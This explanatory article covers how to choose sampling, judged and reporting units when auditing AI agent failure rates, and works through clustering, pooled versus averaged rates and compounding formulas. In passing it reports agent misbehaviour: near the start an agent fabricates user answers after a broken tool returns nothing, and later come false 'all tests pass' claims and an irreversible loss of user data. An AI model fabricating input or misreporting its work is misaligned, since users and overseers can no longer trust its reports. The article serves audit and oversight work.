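# Choosing the sampling unit for agent failure audits: steps, sessions, users or organizations

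## Steps, sessions, users and organizations as units of an audit

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to read files, run commands and send messages, and chooses each action based on the results of earlier ones. Companies that deploy agents keep logs of this work, and auditors read a sample of the logs to estimate how often an agent fails. They can calculate the failure rate per step the agent took, per session of work, per user or per customer organization, and can randomly sample any of these units when choosing which logs to read.

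One logged session can give very different counts depending on the unit. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 sessions with coding agents, describes a planning workflow in which the agent had to interview the user and write the answers into a file that other agents would treat as settled. The agent called its question tool sixteen times, but the tool was broken and returned only an acknowledgment each time, with no answer. After every empty result, the agent named in its reasoning a specific choice that the user had supposedly made. It then committed the file, and the user asked where the answers had come from.

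This log contains at least sixteen failures if an auditor counts steps, but only one if the auditor counts sessions. The study counted one because its judge gives each transcript a single yes or no. The log also has one affected user and one affected organization. If the organization had 5 users, who ran 40 sessions and 4,000 steps that week, and nothing else went wrong, the agent would have failed in 0.4% of steps, in 2.5% of sessions, for 20% of users and in 100% of organizations. All four figures would be correct, but each would give a different impression of the agent to a reader who saw only that one.

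The choice of sampling unit also affects precision. The sixteen invented answers all involve the same faulty tool and the same conversation, so an auditor learns much less about the agent in general from them than from sixteen failures spread across sixteen users.

### The units and how they nest

A *step* is one model call or one tool call by the agent. In a model call, the agent's software sends the conversation so far to the language model and gets a response. In a tool call, it runs an operation such as a file search or a build. A *turn* is one user prompt and everything the agent does until it returns control to the user. A *session* is one or more turns of continuous work with the agent. The *user* is the person or account that gives the prompts, and the *organization* is the company, team or repository to which users and sessions belong.

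Steps are grouped into turns, turns into sessions, sessions by user, and users by organization. Some logs record this structure explicitly. In the event logs that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, documents for its customers, every event has identifiers for the session, user account and organization, and a prompt identifier links all the activity that one prompt triggered. Users don't always fit neatly under one organization, since one person may work in several repositories or for two companies. The auditor then has to decide which organization to assign a session to.

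A *task*, a goal the user wants achieved, does not fit into this hierarchy. A user may fix a bug and draft a release note in one session, or spend a week of sessions on one feature. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026) follows pull requests (proposed code changes) written by GitHub's cloud agent. Each begins with one autonomous run and may continue with any number of rounds between human and agent. An auditor who wants a rate per task first has to group the runs that belong to each task, and few logs have a field that identifies the task.

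"Step" needs the most care of these terms because studies count steps differently. Liu, Qiu and colleagues, in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, a study of GitHub Copilot usage from a group mostly at Microsoft, use it as above, for a single model call or tool call. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) counts each thought, action and result as a separate step, so a single tool call can produce three. In *TraceLab* (2026), a collection of coding-agent traces, a step includes its associated tool calls, and one user request takes on average about 8 steps with 11 tool calls. If each of those steps contains one model call, Liu and colleagues would count 8 model calls plus 11 tool calls, or 19 steps. Two auditors who agree on every failure could therefore report per-step failure rates that differ by a factor of two or more.

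Field names in a log can mislead. *AgentLogs* (2026), a dataset of cloud-agent sessions on GitHub, has a "user" field for each workflow run, but that field records which agent ran. The Copilot agent's account is the "user" for 98.8% of the 554,496 runs, so grouping by this field would attribute nearly all of them to one user. Logs may also lack a reliable way to count turns. In *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026), only two of the four Microsoft 365 workloads log a usable turn counter.

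### What the auditor draws, judges and reports

An audit has three units, which need not be the same. The *sampling unit* is what the auditor draws at random from a list, called the *sampling frame*. The *judged unit* is the stretch of log that a reviewer, human or model, reads before giving a verdict. The *reporting unit* is what is counted in the denominator of the published rate.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected data by repository, judged it by session, and compared products by user turn. The study looks for misalignment, meaning breakdowns that show up when a developer corrects the agent or pushes back. The researchers gathered sessions from 1,639 repositories, partly by crawling chat histories that developers had published on GitHub and partly from *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset from developers who had opted into public logging. A language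 model then read each of the 20,574 sessions whole, because a complaint in turn 8 may make sense only in light of an instruction in turn 3. The misalignment rate per user turn was 0.132 for agents inside a code editor and 0.051 for agents that run in a terminal.

Tang and colleagues used publicly available repositories rather than a random sample, and they say their data lean toward early adopters. An auditor inside a company could keep the same design and fix that weakness by drawing, say, 200 repositories at random from a complete list. The choice of denominator would still matter, because terminal sessions run longer (a median of 5 user turns against 3, and 59 against 25 at the 95th percentile), so their low rate per turn does not establish a low rate per session.

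*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) uses the individual tool call as the unit for sampling, classification and reporting when it studies customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's API. Anthropic had no reliable way to link these customers' requests into sessions, so it sampled and classified 998,481 tool calls and reported the results as shares of tool calls. This is consistent, but as Anthropic points out, it overrepresents deployments that make many calls in a row. The paper finds that 80% of tool calls come from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, but the share of agents with a safeguard could be higher or lower.

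A reviewer may also read one unit and attribute the failure to another, such as by reading a session and naming the step where it went wrong. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for this kind of work, notes that the labeled unit need not be the place where the problem emerges. The failure rate depends on which of the two units the auditor counts.

### Sampling terms

Suppose the auditor draws a *simple random sample* of 400 sessions from a list of 50,000, meaning that every possible set of 400 has the same chance of being picked. Reviewers find that 20 of the 400 sessions failed, so the estimated failure rate is 5%.

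A second draw of 400 would have given a slightly different count, 17 perhaps, or 24. The *standard error* is the typical size of this wobble from draw to draw. For a simple random sample of n units in which a share p failed, it is roughly

√(p(1 − p) / n),

which here is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400), or about 1.1 percentage points. Because n stands under the root, the auditor must read four times as many sessions to halve the standard error.

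A *95% interval* runs from about two standard errors below the estimate to about two above, here from 2.9% to 7.1%. The 95% describes the method. If the auditor repeated the whole draw many times and built an interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. The interval accounts only for chance in which units were drawn. If reviewers overlook half the failures, the estimate and its interval will tend to be too low.

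The formula also treats the 400 sessions as 400 separate pieces of evidence. This is reasonable if the auditor drew them at random from the whole list, but not if the auditor picked 10 users and read 40 sessions from each. One person's sessions share a codebase, a set of tools and a way of writing prompts, so they tend to go well or badly together. Such a group of related units is called a *cluster*. Sessions can cluster within users, and steps certainly cluster within sessions. The intraclass correlation measures how alike units within a cluster are, and the design effect measures the resulting loss of precision. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, accounts for clustering when it compares occupations by computing the 95% intervals on distinct accounts.

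### The size of each level in practice

Liu and colleagues provide the best available data on how many units there are at each level, drawn from a sample of telemetry from GitHub Copilot's coding agent in the first week of June 2026. The last column of the table comes from dividing their totals.

| Unit | Number in the sample | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | 3.2 million | |
| Sessions | 13.5 million | 4.2 per user |
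| Turns | 95.1 million | 7.0 per session |
| Model calls | 760.5 million | 8.0 per turn |
| Tool calls | 774.7 million | 8.1 per turn |

With model calls and tool calls together, that is about 1.5 billion steps, or some 480 for each user in a single week.

The number of tool calls per session is strongly skewed. The median is 13, the mean is 43.6, and one session in ten has more than 111. Users also differ in how many sessions they ran in the week, with a median of 2 and a 90th percentile of 8.

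Because of this skew, a random sample of tool calls over-represents long sessions. A randomly chosen call is more than eight times as likely to come from a given session with 111 calls as from a given session with 13. Liu and colleagues also report that 7.8% of sessions were so long that the agent had to condense its own history to continue, and these sessions hold 38.9% of tool calls. The 7.6% of users who only chatted, without triggering a tool call, would not appear in the sample, whatever the agent told them.

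The exact means are uncertain. Dividing total tool calls by total sessions gives 57 per session, but the study's own summary of sessions gives 43.6, and its text puts the weekday average at 23 to 29. The medians vary too. One chart shows 19 model calls and 20 tool calls per session, while the summary gives 15 and 13. Liu and colleagues say they used a subset of the traces for everything except aggregate totals, which may explain part of the gap. *AgentLogs* has a mean of 45.6 tool calls per session with a non-empty log, close to the 43.6 in the summary, though for a different product that works unattended in the cloud. For planning an audit, these figures probably support nothing more precise than a median in the teens and a mean several times higher.

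Agents take a similar number of actions per prompt across coding products. *SWE-chat* has 2 million tool calls for 229,000 prompts, or about 9 per prompt; Anthropic's report on expertise finds around 10 actions per prompt; *TraceLab* has 11 tool calls per request. But the Microsoft 365 traces, which mix research, assistant, chat and coding work, have fewer than 9 model calls per session (121 million calls in 13.9 million sessions), compared with 56 in the Copilot totals, so an auditor of a customer-service or office agent should not use the Copilot figures.

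The Copilot study's traces are also limited to US regions and two code editors, Visual Studio and VS Code. They contain metadata such as times, token counts, tool names and whether a call succeeded, but no prompts, outputs or code, so Liu and colleagues cannot say how often a session did what the user wanted. They also give no count of organizations, the largest of the four units.

### A definition of failure belongs to a unit

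Before drawing a sample, the auditor needs a written definition of failure that names the unit it applies to. A definition written for steps may not apply to sessions.

For *AgentRx* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing agent failures, annotators read logs step by step and marked a failure wherever the agent did not make progress toward a correct outcome. An invalid tool call counted as a failure even if the agent later recovered. This works well for finding where agents go wrong, but a rule that a session fails if any step in it fails would classify a lot of good work as failure. Liu and colleagues found tool failures in 9% of turns, and failed builds followed by a repair are an ordinary part of programming. Anthropic's data on expertise includes sessions with clear evidence of trouble. A model that read the transcripts judged that 60% of these sessions from novices and about 80% of those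 from more skilled users still ended in at least partial success. *AgentRx* accounts for recovery by separately labeling the earliest failure from which the agent does not recover.

Recovery does not always excuse an earlier failure, though. The judge in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looks for agents that oversell their work. It is instructed to judge at the worst point, so a false "all tests pass" counts even if the agent takes it back three turns later. That seems right for a false statement, because the user may have acted on it in the meantime. A session-level definition therefore has to state how a later repair affects the verdict, a question that barely arises for a single step.

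Moving down from sessions to steps is no safer. Overselling is a mismatch between what the agent told the user and what the log shows, and a reviewer who sees one step at a time may never see both. In the session with the faulty question tool, each of the sixteen calls returned "User has answered your questions", so telemetry that kept only each call's status might well have recorded sixteen successes.

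## Choosing which failure rate to report

With a definition of failure that names its unit, an auditor can turn the reviewers' verdicts into a rate. Each level of the log has its own:

step failure rate = failing steps / all steps

session failure rate = sessions with at least one failure / all sessions

user failure rate = users with at least one failure in the period / users active in the period

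organization failure rate = organizations with at least one failure in the period / organizations active in the period

For sessions, "at least one failure" means a failure under the session definition, which may forgive errors that the agent repaired.

All four rates are shares, so they can't exceed 100%. Some studies instead report the number of failures per session or per turn, which can exceed one. Readers can easily confuse a share with a count when the number is small, because 0.05 failures per session looks like failures in 5% of sessions.

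### A week with light and heavy users

Suppose 1,000 people use an agent in one week. The 900 light users run 2 sessions each, with 10 steps per session. The 100 heavy users run 20 sessions each, with 50 steps per session. In both groups, 10% of sessions fail, and each failed session has exactly one failing step. Sessions fail independently.

| | Light users | Heavy users | All users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
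| Users | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Sessions | 1,800 | 2,000 | 3,800 |
| Steps | 18,000 | 100,000 | 118,000 |
| Failing steps | 180 | 200 | 380 |
| Step failure rate | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.32% |
| Session failure rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| User failure rate for the week | 19% | 88% | 26% |

The last row follows from a user's chance of getting through the week without a failure, which is 0.9², or 81%, for a light user and 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, for a heavy user. On average, 171 light users and 88 heavy users have at least one failure, a total of 259 out of 1,000 users.

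Heavy users have one fifth the per-step failure rate of light users, the same per-session rate, and more than four times the per-user rate. Their per-step rate is lower because each of their failing steps comes with 49 successful ones, compared with 9 for light users. Their per-user rate is higher because they run ten times as many sessions.

The 26% figure depends on the assumption that sessions fail independently. If failures are concentrated among the same users, fewer users are affected. Some concentration is likely, because Tang and colleagues found that misalignment in one session makes it more likely in the repository's next session.

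### Pooled rates and averaged rates

The 0.32% in the table is a *pooled rate*, the number of failing steps divided by the total number of steps. The auditor could instead average the 1,000 users' individual step failure rates, which gives 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.2% = 0.92%, nearly three times as high. Heavy users are 10% of the people but take 85% of the steps, so the pooled rate mostly describes them, while the average mostly describes light users.

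In symbols, let user i take nᵢ steps, of which a share pᵢ fail, and let there be U users. Then

pooled rate = Σ nᵢpᵢ / Σ nᵢ

averaged rate = Σ pᵢ / U

pooled rate − averaged rate = Cov(n, p) / mean(n),

where Cov(n, p) is the covariance across users between how much they use the agent and how often it fails them. If heavy and light users have the same failure rate, the covariance is zero and the two rates agree. If heavy users fail less often per step, the pooled rate is lower. In the example the covariance is −0.71 and the mean is 118 steps, which gives a difference of −0.6 percentage points.

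Statisticians call this *informative cluster size*, meaning that the size of a cluster is related to the outcomes inside it. Here the cluster is the user and its size is the number of steps. Size can be informative for one rate and not for another. In this example, session failure rates are 10% in both groups, so pooling sessions and averaging over users both give 10%.

Much of the recent work on this problem concerns cluster-randomized trials, which assign whole hospitals, schools or villages to a treatment instead of individual people. *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical trial with three clusters of 10 participants, where the treatment effect is 5, and three clusters of 100, where it is 1. The average effect is 1.4 if every participant has equal weight and 3 if every cluster does. Both averages are correct, but they measure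 different quantities. The paper recommends choosing the *estimand*, a precise statement of the quantity that a study sets out to estimate, before the method of analysis.

Their result needs a small adjustment for audits. A trial usually estimates a difference between two treatments, and for a difference in means the two averages disagree only if the treatment effect varies with cluster size. An audit often estimates a level, such as the share of steps that fail, and then the averages disagree if failures are more common in small clusters than in large ones, or the reverse. The problem therefore arises more easily in audits than in trials.

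Kahan and colleagues also discuss why cluster size might be informative. Large hospitals may have more experienced staff, for instance, or better-run hospitals may recruit more patients. Both explanations could plausibly apply to users of agents. Heavy users may be more skilled or work on projects that suit the agent, and people for whom the agent works well may use it more. Failures could also increase use, since someone whose session failed may have to run more sessions to clean up.

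Users and steps are not the only possible weights. *Saturation in G* (2026), a paper on the analysis of cluster-randomized trials, treats both averages as members of one family, in which each cluster has a weight λ. Applied to failure rates, the family is

Σ λᵢpᵢ / Σ λᵢ.

Setting λ to the number of steps gives the pooled rate of 0.32%, and setting it to 1 gives the averaged rate of 0.92%. Setting it to each user's number of sessions gives 0.58%, which in this example is also the average of each session's step failure rate. "The average failure rate per step" could mean any of these three figures, so an auditor who publishes such a figure has to state whether steps, sessions or users have equal weight.

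The size of the gap in practice is less certain. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials*, reanalyzed a trial of blood transfusion rules in six hospitals and found that the two averages differed by more than 10% for 5 of 17 outcomes. On one health score, the effect was 4.15 points with equal weight per patient and 2.84 with equal weight per hospital. The evidence is weak, because six hospitals are very few and both intervals for that score include zero. But the largest hospital had only about twice as many patients as the smallest, while a heavy user in the example takes 50 times as many steps as a light one. The gap tends to grow with the variation in cluster size, and real agent use is strongly skewed, so auditors have more reason to worry about it than someone analyzing the hospital trial.

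A simple check is to group users by how much they used the agent and compare failure rates across the groups. Blette, Kahan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Informative Cluster Size in Cluster Randomized Trials*, develop formal tests for trials. A null result may only mean that the sample was small, so publishing both the pooled and the averaged rate seems sensible whenever they differ enough to change a decision.

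The averaged rate gives a user with one session as much weight as a user with a hundred, even though a single session can only produce a rate of 0% or 100%. If many users have just one or two sessions, their individual rates are very noisy, and the average may be less precise than the pooled rate.

Standard software can also produce a figure that matches neither average. A mixed-effects model, a common tool for clustered data, weights each cluster by its size and how alike its members are, to make the estimate more precise. Kahan and colleagues show that when cluster size is informative, the resulting estimate can be biased for both averages, and that a larger sample does not remove the bias. An auditor can avoid this by calculating the weighted average directly.

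### Why a user rate needs a time period

A longer audit raises the share of users who have experienced a failure, because each new session is another chance for one, but it does not change the verdict on any finished session. In the example, 26% of users experience a failure in the first week. If the same 1,000 people continue at the same pace, the figure rises to 61% after four weeks and 93% after twelve, even though the agent's reliability has not changed. The statement "a quarter of users experienced a failure" therefore means very little without a time period.

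The period also determines which users are in the denominator. A longer period includes more people who tried the agent once and never returned, and they lower the rate because they had only one session in which something could go wrong. People who joined halfway through have a similar effect. The auditor also needs a rule for who counts as active. Users who only chatted with the agent belong in the denominator if the definition of failure covers wrong answers in chat, but probably not if it covers only actions.

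The auditor can also fix the number of sessions instead of the dates. In their first two sessions of the week, 19% of light users and 19% of heavy users encounter a failure, so the gap between 19% and 88% comes entirely from the amount of use. Fixing the number of sessions is a fairer way to compare groups, but the auditor still needs the calendar period to count how many people encountered a failure that week.

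Failure rates per organization rise even faster. Suppose the 1,000 users belong to 20 companies, each with 45 light and 5 heavy users. Each company then runs 190 sessions a week, and the chance that all of them go well is about 2 in a billion. The weekly organization failure rate is almost exactly 100%, and would remain so if a new release halved the session failure rate. A rate per organization is therefore close to useless for common failures unless the period is very short, but it is informative for rare ones. A failure that occurs in one session out of 10,000 would affect an average of about 1.9% of these companies each week.

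### Editor and terminal sessions

The choice of denominator has a large effect in the 20,574 sessions that Tang and colleagues studied. Per user turn, the misalignment rate was 2.6 times as high in code editors as in terminals (0.132 versus 0.051). Per session, it was only about 1.25 times as high, because terminal sessions are longer.

The ratio per session is approximate and comes from arithmetic on the paper's tables, but it fits the session lengths that Tang and colleagues report. For the ratio to fall from 2.6 to 1.25, terminal sessions must average about 2.1 times as many user turns. They have 1.7 times as many at the median and 2.4 times as many at the 95th percentile. Anyone who needs a more exact figure can calculate it from the replication package, which has metadata for every session.

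These figures count episodes of misalignment, not sessions. A language model extracted candidate episodes from each session, and a validation step discarded any without enough evidence in the conversation, such as those in which the developer had not visibly objected. This left 16,118 episodes, or an average of 0.78 per session. Because one session can contain several episodes, the share of sessions with any misalignment could be lower than 78%.

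Even the smaller ratio is weak evidence about whether editors make agents worse because, as Tang and colleagues point out, the editor and terminal groups differ in which agents people used and what they asked for. The study also relies on developers' complaints, so neither rate includes a small coding error that someone in an editor fixes by hand without comment.

### Pushback and success in the same dataset

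In the September 2026 version of *SWE-chat*, users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts in Claude Code sessions, but only 12.5% of all sessions had a success rating below 50 out of 100.

The dataset has almost 18,000 agent sessions from 707 public repositories. They come from developers who installed an open-source tool made by Entire.io, which saves the sessions alongside the code. To find pushback, a language model labeled each prompt as a correction, a rejection, a failure report or none of these, using the conversation up to that prompt. Interruptions, which the logs record directly, came to 4.5% of turns, and pushback to 45.7%. A model rated success using the whole conversation and a summary of the tool calls.

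The gap probably arises because the prompt figure measures friction during the work, while the session figure measures the result. The change of unit from prompts to sessions is unlikely to explain it. If all the pushback came from the 12.5% of sessions with low ratings, those sessions would need to contain about half of all prompts, and users would have to object to nearly every one. It is much more likely that many sessions with pushback ended well. A user who corrects the agent at turn 3 and has working code by turn 6 adds to both the pushback figure and the success figure. Some corrections also supply information that the user had left out, so they are not really agent failures.

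The two figures also cover different sessions, because the prompt figure is limited to Claude Code, which accounts for about 69% of the dataset, while the session figure includes every agent. Human annotators broadly agreed with the model, giving an average score of 50 or more to 88 of the 100 sessions they checked. But the success figure is probably still too high, because sessions never reach the repository if the user abandons the agent's output entirely. *SWE-chat* calculates that if such sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero, the mean rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6. On the same assumptions, the share of sessions rated 50 or more would fall from 87.5% to 70%.

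Rates with the same unit can still differ widely. Tang and colleagues took part of their terminal data from *SWE-chat*, but they report 0.051 episodes per user turn for terminal sessions, about a tenth of the 50.2% in *SWE-chat*. Different definitions of failure probably explain much of the gap. Tang and colleagues counted breakdowns, each of which could span several turns, and their validation step kept only a little over half of the candidates. *SWE-chat* counts every prompt in which the user corrected, rejected or interrupted something. An auditor who compares a result with a published rate has to match the definition of failure as well as the denominator.

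The dataset also gives a good reason to look at averaged rates. About 16% of its sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. That repository counts as much as 113 average-sized ones in a pooled session rate, but has a weight of only 1 in 707 in an average over repositories. If the aim is to describe how agents perform across open-source projects, one company's work on its own logging tool should not get 16% of the weight.

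### Matching the rate to the decision

An engineer debugging a tool needs that tool's step rate, which is its failing calls divided by all calls to it. The broken question tool had a failure rate of 100%, but its failures would be easy to miss in a rate for all steps. Calls can be pooled across users here because a heavy user's call tests the tool just as well as a light user's. The number of sessions affected also helps in deciding what to fix first, since an agent that keeps retrying can produce forty failing calls in one session.

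Step failure rates are risky for comparing releases, because the release affects how many steps the agent takes. If a new version takes twice as many steps to do the same work, and 10% of sessions still fail because of one bad step each, the step failure rate halves without any benefit to users. A session failure rate avoids this problem if people divide their work into sessions as before. If the new version leads them to put a week's work in one session, a failure rate per task would be better, if it can be calculated from the logs.

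The mix of use has to stay the same too. If terminal turns grow from 20% to 80% of all turns, while the rates that Tang and colleagues found stay at 0.051 for terminal turns and 0.132 for the rest, the overall rate falls from 0.116 to 0.067. That is a drop of 42%, although no agent has improved. In their data, the overall rate per turn declined between February 2025 and April 2026, but terminal sessions are concentrated in the later months, and they warn that changes in the models are hard to separate from changes in this mix. An auditor can control for the mix by comparing releases within each product and each band of use, then combining the results with the same weights for both releases.

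An improvement is usually clearest when published as an absolute difference in failure rates. If a new release lowers the step failure rate by 0.1 percentage points for both the light and heavy users in the earlier example, the pooled and averaged rates also fall by 0.1 points each. In relative terms, however, the pooled rate falls by 31% and the averaged rate by 11%. Odds ratios are even harder to compare. *Demystifying estimands in cluster-randomised trials* (2023) explains that the pooled and averaged odds ratios typically differ even when outcomes vary with cluster size but the treatment effect does not.

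A customer who asks about risk wants to know what will happen to people like them. The overall user rate of 26% is a poor answer because it describes neither light users, whose rate is 19% a week, nor heavy users, whose rate is 88%. The auditor should give the session failure rate for similar work and the user rate at the customer's own level of use. When the auditor is informing many customers at once, the averaged rate is closer to a typical customer's experience, while the pooled rate may mostly reflect a few very large accounts.

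Kahan and colleagues make a similar distinction for trials. For a hospital program meant to reduce deaths, they favor equal weight per patient, because that gives the effect on the whole population. For a program meant to change how doctors prescribe antibiotics, they suggest that equal weight per doctor may also be of interest. By analogy, a company that wants to know how much of its agents' work goes wrong should pool, and one that wants to know how well its agents serve users should average over users.

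To judge how widely harm is spread, the auditor needs the user and organization rates for a stated period, along with the number of failures. In the example, 380 failures reach about 259 people. If they had all fallen on heavy users, they would have reached at most 100 people, and the overall session failure rate would still be 10%. None of these rates measures how bad each failure was. In 90.5% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found, developers lost only effort or trust, but 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse, including a developer's loss of user data. An auditor concerned with such harm should calculate its user and organization rates separately, because the common, minor failures would hide it in a combined rate.

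## How step, session and user failure rates relate

An auditor who has only a step failure rate can estimate the session failure rate from it, and the usual calculation starts from success. If each step fails with probability p, it succeeds with probability 1 − p. If the steps are independent, a session of n steps gets through all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Otherwise the session fails, so

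session failure rate = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 0.2% of tool calls fail, a session with 13 calls, the median in the Copilot data, would fail 2.6% of the time. A session with 43.6 calls, the mean, would fail 8.4% of the time, and one with 111 calls, the 90th percentile, would fail 20% of the time.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a paper on how well language models carry out long tasks, solves the formula for the number of steps a model can take before its chance of success drops to a given level. At a step failure rate of 0.2%, that chance drops to 50% after 346 steps. At 0.1%, it takes 693 steps, so halving a small step failure rate doubles the number of steps an agent can take before reaching the same chance of success.

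The calculation assumes that all steps are equally risky, that they fail independently, and that a single failing step ruins the session. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* states these assumptions and reports that models' accuracy per step is not constant and that models may correct their own mistakes. Agent logs violate all three assumptions, and some of the resulting errors make the estimate too high while others make it too low.

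### Sessions of different lengths and risks

It is tempting to put the mean session length into the formula and treat the answer as the average session failure rate. The answer will be too high. As n grows, the curve 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ flattens, because extra steps matter less in a session that would probably have failed anyway. Its second derivative in n is −(ln(1 − p))²(1 − p)ⁿ, which is always negative, so the curve is concave. For any concave curve f, Jensen's inequality gives

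mean of f(n) ≤ f(mean of n).

Suppose nine sessions in ten have 13 tool calls and the tenth has 319, which again makes the mean 43.6. If 0.2% of calls fail, the short sessions fail 2.6% of the time and the long ones 47%. The average is 7.0%, while the formula with the mean length gives 8.4%. At 2% per call, the average is 31% and the formula gives 59%. Using the median length is no better. It gives 2.6% in the first case because it doesn't reflect the long sessions.

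A mean step rate causes the same problem when some sessions are riskier than others, because the formula is also concave in p. Suppose every session has 50 tool calls. Each call has a 2% chance of failing in one-tenth of sessions and no chance of failing in the rest. The mean step rate is 0.2%, so the formula gives a session failure rate of 9.5%. The true rate is 6.4%, because 64% of the risky sessions fail and none of the others do.

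Differences in risk between the steps of one session have the opposite effect, slightly raising the session's failure rate. If 49 of the 50 calls are perfectly safe and one has a 10% chance of failing, the mean is still 0.2% per call, but the session fails 10% of the time. This is the highest session failure rate possible for that mean, whether or not the calls fail independently.

### Bounds that hold under any dependence

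The number of sessions with a failure can't exceed the number of failures. A session also can't fail less often than its riskiest step. For n steps with the same failure rate p, therefore,

p ≤ session failure rate ≤ min(1, np),

however the failures depend on each other. With 50 steps at 0.2%, the session rate lies somewhere between 0.2% and 10%. It is 0.2% if the steps always fail together and 10% if no session ever has two failing steps.

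If steps fail independently, the session failure rate is 9.5%, close to the top of the range. So when failures are rare, the compounding formula can greatly overestimate the session failure rate but only slightly underestimate it. In the week with light and heavy users, the heavy users' session failure rate was 10% rather than 9.5% because each failed session had exactly one failing step.

The same reasoning connects sessions to users. In that week, the 900 light users had 180 failed sessions. With two sessions each, between 90 and 180 of them had a failure. The 100 heavy users had 200 failed sessions, which could have been every session of just 10 people or been spread across all 100. Across both groups, a session failure rate of 10% could therefore mean that anywhere from 10% to 28% of users were affected. If sessions fail independently, the share is 26%, again near the top of the range.

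These bounds use the failure count for each group. If an auditor knew only that 380 of 3,800 sessions failed, the share of users affected could be anywhere from 1.9% (19 heavy users whose sessions all failed) to 38% (380 users with one failure each). If the log has user identifiers, counting the affected users is much better than estimating their number from the session rate.

### Retries and repairs

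The formula also counts a session as failed if any step in it failed, including steps that the agent repaired. Suppose the agent repairs a share r of its failing steps before they do any harm. The rate that matters for the session is then p(1 − r), and the formula becomes

session failure rate = 1 − (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ.

At 43.6 tool calls per session and a 2% failure rate per call, 59% of sessions fail if any failing call counts as a session failure. If the agent repairs nine in ten failing calls and only the unrepaired ones count, the session failure rate drops to 8.4%. A modest error in the estimated repair rate therefore matters more than most refinements to the estimated failure rate per call.

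The best production data on failing tool calls come from the Copilot study, but they are hard to convert into a rate per call. Liu and colleagues report tool failures in 9% of turns, with a mean of 7.6 tool calls per turn. If all calls failed independently at the same rate, that rate would be 1.2% per call. They publish success rates by tool, but no overall rate per call to compare this with. File reads and code searches succeed nearly every time, but success falls to roughly 73% among tools that run commands, build code and edit files.

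Those three tools account for 23.2% of calls. If each failed 27% of the time, their failures alone would make up 6.3% of all calls, about five times the 1.2%. But Liu and colleagues do not make clear whether 73% applies to all three tools or only to the worst. If it applies only to file editing, which accounts for 1.3% of calls, that tool adds less than half a percentage point. The overall rate could therefore be above or below 1.2%.

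The 9% figure is uncertain too. It seems to come from a grouping of turns by workflow, in which 9.1% of turns fall into a type with extended retry loops and a median of 36 model calls. A turn where one build failed and the agent fixed it immediately may well have gone into another group, such as the 19.0% of turns that alternate between reading, editing and building. If so, more than 9% of turns contain a failing call. Another 20.2% of turns make no tool calls, so they can't contain a failing one. The 9% figure probably best represents the share of turns with serious tool trouble, and it is not a sound basis for calculating a rate per call.

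Many of these failures are useful. A failed build returns the compiler's error messages, and Liu and colleagues note that failed calls often give the agent the diagnostics it needs to make progress. In one turn they trace, a command fails, and the agent checks the errors, edits a file, rebuilds and runs the command again. The turn takes 36 model calls and 35 tool calls. Their data do not show how many such turns ended well, so r can't be estimated from them.

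In *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence from an IT benchmark. They used a list of 14 failure modes to label 310 runs in which an agent investigated simulated outages. One mode, repeating a step, appeared in over 90% of the successful runs by the model Kimi-K2. Repetition is often sensible in this work, since an engineer may check the same metric several times to see whether a service has stabilized. An auditor who failed every run with a repeated step would reject nearly all of that model's successful runs.

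Sorting the modes into harmless and fatal ones is harder than this example suggests, because the same kind of error can be either, depending on whether anything later in the run exposes it. Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification, where the agent wrongly concludes that it has succeeded, the strongest predictor of failure, but their closing list includes it among the recoverable modes.

Errors are more dangerous when nothing exposes them. *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of 1,794 annotated runs by command-line coding agents, finds that failures typically begin early and often stay hidden until the agent can no longer recover. It describes most of them as epistemic, meaning they concern what the agent knows or believes. A failed build is likely to be repaired because it produces a visible error, whereas a wrong belief about the codebase produces no error code to count.

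### One error, many failing steps

An error that the agent doesn't repair can cause more errors. Sebin and colleagues found an average of 2.6 distinct failure modes per failed run for Gemini-3-Flash, 4.7 for Kimi-K2 and 5.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. In the GPT-OSS runs, a small mismatch in reasoning early on often led the agent away from its instructions and then off the task entirely.

These figures count failure modes, not steps, so a mode that occurs in twenty steps adds one to the count, and a single step may show several modes. They still show how a count of errors can distort a comparison between models. GPT-OSS-120B did far worse on the tasks, with a mean recall of 12.4% compared with 75.5% for Gemini-3-Flash. Counting all failure modes would widen that gap by a further factor of two, because each GPT-OSS-120B failure has twice as many labels.

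*AgentRx* counts failing steps and labels the first unrecovered failure in each run as critical. The totals for three of the systems in the benchmark are as follows.

| System | Failed runs | All failures | Failures per failed run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Magentic-One (web and file tasks) | 44 | 295 | 6.7 |
| Flash (cloud incidents) | 42 | 55 | 1.3 |
| τ-bench (retail service) | 39 | 52 | 1.3 |

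Magentic-One produces 73% of failures if an auditor counts every failure, but 35% if the auditor counts one critical failure per run. The median run has 33 steps in Magentic-One and 36 in τ-bench, so length does not explain the difference between them. Magentic-One uses several agents under an orchestrator, which may give an early error more ways to spread, though the benchmark doesn't test this.

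Annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per run to find the critical step by hand, so *AgentRx* also includes an automated method. It derives rules from the tool specifications, any written policy and the run so far, checks each step against the rules that apply to it, and logs the violations with evidence. A language model then uses the log to identify the first step whose violations are enough to explain the failure.

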